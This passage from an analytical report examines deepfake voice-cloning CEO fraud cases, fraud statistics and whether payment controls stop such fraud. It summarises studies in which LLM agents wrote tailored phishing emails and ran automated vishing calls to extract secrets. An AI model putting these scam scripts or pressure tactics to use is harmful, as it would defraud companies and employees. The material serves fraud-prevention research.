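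The comparison still rests on only one pair of cases. Brinsa points out that the indictment does not include the reason the New York back office stepped in. Perhaps a rule required it to confirm new accounts, or someone happened to notice a strange beneficiary. There is no public account of the Rhode Island bank's controls either. The bank may have had no second check, or it may have had one just like New York's that failed in this case. If it had the same check, the comparison would show only that back offices sometimes catch these frauds, not that they decide the outcome.

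### Ferrari, WPP and Singapore

Other attempts failed for different reasons, and payment controls deserve the credit in fewer of them than the view's supporters might hope.

In July 2024 a Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages that appeared to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ferrari Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO*, the messages came from an unfamiliar number and described a large acquisition that required an immediate nondisclosure agreement. They also claimed that Italy's market regulator and stock exchange already knew about it. In the phone call that followed, the executive asked the impersonator for the title of a book that Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the call ended abruptly. Fortune (2024) attributes this account to unnamed people, and Ferrari declined to comment.

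A personal question stopped the fraud at Ferrari. Like a code word, it tested what the caller knew, so a better clone would not have helped. But the executive asked it after noticing slightly mechanical intonation in the voice, and might not have done so if the clone had been smoother. The case therefore supports the claim that better cloning cannot defeat some checks, but it also shows the risk of relying on an employee's suspicion to prompt them.

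In an attempted fraud reported in May 2024, criminals imitated Mark Read, chief executive of the advertising group WPP, on a Microsoft Teams call, according to The Star's *Ferrari narrowly dodges deepfake scam simulating deal-hungry CEO* (2024). Tech Monitor reports that they wanted money and personal information and got neither, but it does not identify the check that stopped them. The case is therefore weak evidence for or against the view that payment controls decide the outcome.

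In a Singapore case, the fraud succeeded, but the authorities then recovered the money. On 24 March 2025, someone posing as a multinational's chief financial officer sent its finance director a WhatsApp message, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam*. A supposed lawyer then called to stress confidentiality, and the director signed a nondisclosure agreement. The fraudsters brought a planned video conference forward by a day, to 25 March, leaving the director less time to think. The director joined a Zoom meeting with deepfakes of the chief executive and others, and the next day transferred more than US$499,000 from the company's HSBC account to a local mule account.

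No check stopped the payment. The director realised what was happening only when the fraudsters asked for another US$1.4 million on 27 March, and then alerted HSBC. The bank immediately told the police Anti-Scam Centre, which traced more than US$494,000 to accounts in Hong Kong and asked its counterpart there for help. By 28 March the Hong Kong police had withheld all of that money, and the Singapore police had seized the remaining US$5,000 or so in the mule account.

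Speed made the recovery possible. The director raised the alarm one day after paying, whereas at Arup a week or more probably passed between the transfers and the call to head office. The two police forces also had a working relationship through FRONTIER+, a network of anti-scam centres in seven jurisdictions that began in October 2024. Tracing and freezing money doesn't require anyone to detect a cloned voice, so in that sense the recovery fits the view. But it depended on the fraudsters making a second demand, which exposed them, as in the 2019 case of the British energy company. If they had stopped after the first payment, they might have had time to turn it into cryptocurrency.

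### Do the successes give a fair picture?

A sceptic can reply that a few publicised cases of stopped fraud can't show how often checks work, because companies that catch a fake chief executive have more reason to talk about it than companies that lose money. Greig, who wants companies to be more open, told the World Economic Forum that frauds like Arup's happen more often than many people realise.

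The indictment is less open to this objection, since it covers one group's failures as well as its successes and comes from prosecutors, not a company's press office. It alleges that the group targeted thousands of companies. The six itemised losses total about $31.9 million, an average of $5.3 million each. If the other victims lost similar amounts, about 24 companies paid in total. If the others lost only $1 million each, about a hundred paid. Either way, the great majority of the companies it targeted kept their money.

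Controls may not explain much of that. "Targeted" could mean only that a company was sent an email, and many recipients probably deleted it or never read it. Judging the controls would require knowing how many employees the fake chief executive persuaded and how many of their payments someone else then stopped. The coverage of the indictment describes only one such case, in New York, and there may be others that the prosecutors had no reason to include.

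### When the script attacks the control

The "Lawyer Call" script raises the more serious objection. If an impostor persuades an employee not to consult anyone, the employee never makes the callback, however well it would have worked. The Singapore fraudsters also had the finance director sign a nondisclosure agreement before the deepfake meeting. On this argument, the impostor also attacks the payment controls, and a more convincing voice makes that attack more effective.

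This is right about controls that an employee must choose to use, but much less so about compulsory ones. Advice to call back when in doubt fails once a familiar voice has removed the doubt, or once a lawyer has made calling back feel like misconduct. The New York employee had been persuaded and had authorised the wire, but the back office stopped it. To get past a compulsory check, the impostor has to deceive a second person, who may never have spoken to the impostor and has no reason to keep the secret.

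Such a check is possible even when a real acquisition has to stay secret. A colleague can confirm that the chief executive ordered a payment of a certain size to a certain account without learning what the payment is for. Brinsa adds that a company has to stand behind an employee who delays a wire transfer, even if the caller really was the boss. Otherwise employees will abandon the rule when an executive, or someone impersonating one, gets angry.

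A compulsory check can still fail if the fraudsters deceive someone senior enough, as they did at Fideuram. For a check to work there, the finance director would have needed the authority to hold back the chairman's €95 million until the parent bank or the law firm had confirmed the deal.

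## Where the two views part, and what the evidence shows

The two views differ on how often a cloned voice persuades an employee, how often a control then stops the payment, and whether a persuasive call also weakens that control.

### Does a voice deceive more people than text?

AI can already write a convincing email, so a cloned voice matters only if it deceives people an email would not. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, measured how well AI-written emails work. They recruited 101 people in and around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and divided them at random into four groups.

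One group got an ordinary spam email, toned down to get past filters. Human experts wrote the email for another group, which offered a research collaboration. For the remaining participants, a software agent searched the web for each person's projects, interests and colleagues, and a language model wrote an individual email from what it found. A person checked half of these emails and corrected them where necessary.

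| Email | Share of recipients who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Adapted spam | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI, checked by a person | 56% |

With about 25 people in each group, chance could shift the higher figures by almost 20 percentage points either way. The experiment therefore shows that tailored emails worked better than spam, but not that AI and human experts are equally good. AI's cost advantage is clearer, since researching a target and writing the email by hand took about 34 minutes, while the automated version cost about four cents.

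Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, ran a similar experiment with phone calls. They used commercial services to build ViKing, a system that transcribed what the other person said, composed a reply with a language model, and spoke it in a synthetic voice. The 240 participants, recruited online, each played a secretary at an invented company and took three calls. Two of the callers asked only for public information. The other tried to get a secret, which was either the chief executive's direct number or the secretary's password or social security number. Of the participants, 124 (52 percent) revealed the secret.

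The 54 percent rate for emails and the 52 percent rate for calls are hard to compare because the tests differed in several ways, any of which could matter more than the choice of channel. Clicking a link is a much smaller step than giving a stranger a password. The people who clicked were reading their own email and did not know about the test, whereas the "secretaries" knew they were playing a part and were guarding only made-up secrets. The AI emails also drew on a detailed profile of each target, while the callers knew little more than a name.

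Neither study compares the channels directly. Figueiredo and colleagues cite earlier research reporting that phone fraud succeeds more often than email fraud, but their own experiment had no email group. ViKing also used stock voices that no participant could have recognised, so the experiment tested whether a live conversation can extract a secret, not whether a familiar voice can. The listening experiments and the Fideuram case make that second possibility worrying. The 2026 test of scam scripts by Bhatti and colleagues does not fill the gap, because its listeners judged whether a voice was human, not whether to comply with the request.

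A better experiment would send the same payment request to similar employees by email, in a stranger's voice, or in a clone of their boss's voice, and count how many entered the payment. The difference between the results for the two voices would show how much recognizing the boss's voice increases compliance. Many companies already test their staff with fake phishing emails, so this is feasible, although the boss would have to agree.

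### How much money is lost through cloning?

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 24,768 complaints of business email compromise made to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, with losses of $3.05 billion. According to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* (2026), the report was the first annual edition to count AI-related complaints separately. Only 135 of the business email compromise complaints were AI-related, and they accounted for $30.3 million, about 1 percent of the losses.

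This figure could be too high or too low as a measure of cloning. The FBI calls a complaint AI-related if it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", so the figure would include a complaint about an email that the victim thinks a chatbot wrote, but miss one involving a clone that the victim never suspected. The bureau believes many victims of investment scams do not realise how far AI may be involved.

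The breakdown by type of crime is also incomplete. AI-related losses total $893 million, mostly from investment scams, but the amounts listed for individual crimes add up to only about $799 million. Even if the missing amount, about $95 million, were all from business email compromise, AI's share of business email compromise losses would be only about 4 percent.

The New York indictment suggests that the FBI's figure is too low. The five American organisations whose losses prosecutors itemise allegedly lost about $20 million to a single group. That is two thirds of the losses from AI-related business email compromise that the FBI recorded nationwide in 2025, although at least one of the five losses dates from 2024. But even if the FBI captured only a tenth of the true amount, AI would still account for only about 10 percent of all losses from business email compromise.

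Fraudsters can still take very large sums without voice or video cloning. *25 Defendants Convicted in International $215M Scam That Targeted 1,000+ Victims* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Ohio, 2026) describes a group that broke into email accounts, read the correspondence until it understood the victims' business, and then sent payment requests that fitted what the recipients were expecting. The group took about $215 million, or around $215,000 per victim, and the prosecutors mention no AI.

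The six losses itemised in New York average about 25 times as much, though prosecutors may have chosen the largest. Perhaps cloned voices are most useful for extracting one huge, unusual payment, while a hacked mailbox is enough to divert routine ones, but two cases are too few to tell.

The Hong Kong Government had counted three deepfake frauds by the end of May 2024. The Standard's *HK police upgrade Scameter app with AI engine scam rankings* (2025) describes another, in which fraudsters used a deepfake of the victim's acquaintance to redirect transfers of virtual assets. It was the city's largest single fraud in the first nine months of 2025. But the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Work Related to Safeguarding Information Security* (2026) reports no deepfake scams from January to May 2026.

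| Period | Deepfake fraud recorded in Hong Kong | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Loan applications with swapped faces | HK$200,000 |
| January 2024 | Arup | About HK$200 million |
| May 2024 | Second multinational with a UK head office | Almost HK$4 million |
| January to September 2025 | Impersonation of an acquaintance (largest fraud of the period) | HK$145 million |
| January to May 2026 | None | None |

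A few very large cases can dominate these figures, which do not show a steady rise. Lo (2024) reported that the number of online frauds in Hong Kong rose by less than 1 percent in the first five months of 2024, while losses rose by 37 percent, or about HK$590 million. A police insider partly blamed two deepfake cases, the Arup fraud and one in May, which together account for about a third of that increase.

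The zero for early 2026 is some evidence that cloning fraud is not spreading quickly, but a case is counted only if someone recognises a deepfake and records it as one. Hong Kong China News Agency's *香港有騙徒偽裝受害者父親發訊息詐騙千萬港元* (2026) shows how difficult that can be. In a case that police publicised in July 2026, fraudsters took over a man's WhatsApp account and sent his son voice messages that sounded very like the father. The son made several transfers, losing more than HK$10 million, and learned of the fraud only when police contacted him. Police warned that fraudsters may use AI to imitate voices, but did not say that these fraudsters had.

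Police may also have no reason to record the technology used in a crime. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ11* (2026) explains that police keep no separate count of blackmail cases involving AI, because AI is a tool and not a category of crime.

Growth percentages are even weaker evidence. In June 2024 a Hong Kong legislator cited a study that reportedly found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in the first quarter of that year. The police had recorded one case in that quarter and none in the same quarter of 2023, so the study must have counted something else. Many such figures come from companies that sell fraud detection, which benefit from alarming numbers. They often count suspicious attempts against their own customers, and that count can rise because the company has signed up more customers or improved its software, even if criminals are no more active. A large percentage increase can also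 involve few cases, since a rise from 2 to 20 is tenfold.

Police could get better figures by asking every victim whether the fraud involved a phone call, a voice message or a video meeting. Victims can usually answer that, but they often cannot tell whether AI produced the voice. If companies also recorded calls about large payments, investigators could check a sample of the recordings for cloning.

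### Do people follow verification rules under pressure?

The ViKing study gives some idea of how people respond to instructions about protecting information. Figueiredo and colleagues divided the participants into four groups of 60 and gave each successive group a stronger warning.

| Instructions to the "secretary" | Disclosed the secret | Refused | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act professionally | 46 | 6 | 6 |
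| Do not give confidential information to unknown callers | 35 | 5 | 16 |
| Same rule, with examples such as passwords and direct numbers | 23 | 25 | 11 |
| Stronger warning, including news of earlier phone attacks on the company | 20 | 25 | 15 |

The few remaining calls ended with a technical fault or a wrong answer. The general rule mostly led more people to put the caller off. When the instructions included examples, outright refusals rose from 5 to 25. Learning that the company had already been attacked made little further difference. An instruction such as "call back before paying any new account" may therefore work better than telling staff to be careful. However, a third of the most strongly warned participants still gave the secret away.

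Of the 116 participants who did not disclose the secret, 48 deferred by offering to transfer the caller to a colleague or asking for an email to the company's general address. Figueiredo and colleagues describe this as starting a callback procedure, but it was not a callback in the usual sense, and neither step establishes who is calling. The bot hung up at that point, whereas a determined fraudster could have followed up with an email or a call from a fake lawyer.

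The experiment probably put people under much less pressure than a real fraud would, because they could refuse a stranger in a role-play without the worry about their job that an employee may feel when refusing the boss. The experiment also did not test dual authorisation, because participants could release the information they were guarding without anyone's approval.

Real cases show that a check can also fail for reasons other than pressure. A callback, for example, works only if the fraudster does not control the channel. If the son in Hong Kong had replied on WhatsApp to ask whether the request was genuine, he would have been writing to the fraudsters, even though the account was his father's. This is why the police advised people to phone the person.

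In the Ohio case, one of the people supposed to check the money took part in the fraud. Lon Goodman owned a currency exchange near Chicago that received cashier's checks bought with about $50 million of the stolen money. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Ohio said Goodman accepted false customer information and continued after banks warned that some of the checks had been bought with stolen funds. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy.

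Two cases, like those of the American banks in the New York indictment, cannot show how often employees follow the rules. A company could find out by sending its own offices simulated payment requests, some of them urgent and secret. In randomly chosen offices, the payment system would block payments to a new account until a second person had recorded a callback. In the others, staff would only have instructions to call. The company could then compare how many payments each group of offices sent unchecked, with and without a demand for secrecy.

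### How a demand for secrecy changes the odds

An invented example shows why that comparison matters. Suppose a fraudulent email convinces 5 percent of targets and a call in a cloned voice convinces 20 percent. Suppose also that the company's checks normally get skipped or fail 5 percent of the time, but 50 percent of the time when a caller demands secrecy.

| Approach | Targets convinced | Checks skipped or failed | Attempts that end in a loss |
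|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Call | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Call demanding secrecy | 20% | 50% | 10% |

The secretive call succeeds 40 times as often as the email. It is four times as persuasive, and the weakened checks raise its success rate another tenfold. An experiment that measured only how many people a voice convinces would miss the effect of the weakened checks, which is the larger of the two.

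But an email can demand secrecy too, as the first message at Arup did. If that made the checks fail as often as they do for the secretive call, the email would succeed in 2.5 percent of attempts, and the call's advantage would again be only fourfold. If employees keep a secret for a familiar voice but not for an email, the view that impersonation outruns verification is much stronger. The view that controls decide the outcome is stronger if the company can hold the failure rate near 5 percent whatever the caller says. With a compulsory check that did this, even the secretive call would succeed in only 1 percent of attempts.

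### Can software detect a fraud during a call?

Software could help if it warned the employee before the money left. In an encouraging test on email, Heiding and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to judge how suspicious 381 messages were. It flagged 97 percent of the 363 phishing emails and none of the 18 legitimate ones. It caught all nine phishing emails written by human experts but only 81 percent of the ordinary ones taken from online databases, so a tool that catches sophisticated fraud may still miss everyday attempts.

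Eighteen legitimate emails are also far too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A system that wrongly flagged 15 percent of genuine messages would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the 18.

False alarms matter even more on calls, because nearly all calls about payments are genuine. Suppose a company receives 10,000 such calls a year, 10 of them from impostors. A detector that caught nine of the ten but also flagged 5 percent of the genuine calls would raise about 500 false alarms. After dozens of these, an employee would have good reason to ignore the next alarm.

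Detecting a cloned voice is also a different task from detecting a suspicious email. Voice detectors typically learn from real and synthetic speech, and they tend to do worse on cloning systems and recording conditions that were not in their training data. On a phone line, compression and background noise can also hide the traces a detector relies on. A high score on clean recordings from familiar systems is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on a live call.

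Software could instead look for signs of fraud in what the caller is asking for. Claude judged the emails mainly by features such as the sender's details, not by whether AI had written them. In 2024, ViKing could already transcribe speech and respond to it during a phone call, so a similar system could listen for mentions of a secret acquisition, a new account number or an instruction not to tell colleagues. A better clone would not help the fraudster avoid this kind of detection, though changing the story might.

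A fair test of a detector would use phone calls and video meetings made with cloning systems newer than the detector, include thousands of genuine calls, and record whether employees acted on the warnings. In the invented example, losses would fall from 10 percent of attempts to 1 percent if software warned employees about nine in ten of the secretive calls and they always stopped. The compulsory check achieves the same reduction without analysing the voice, so a detector would add most where employees still choose whether to call back.
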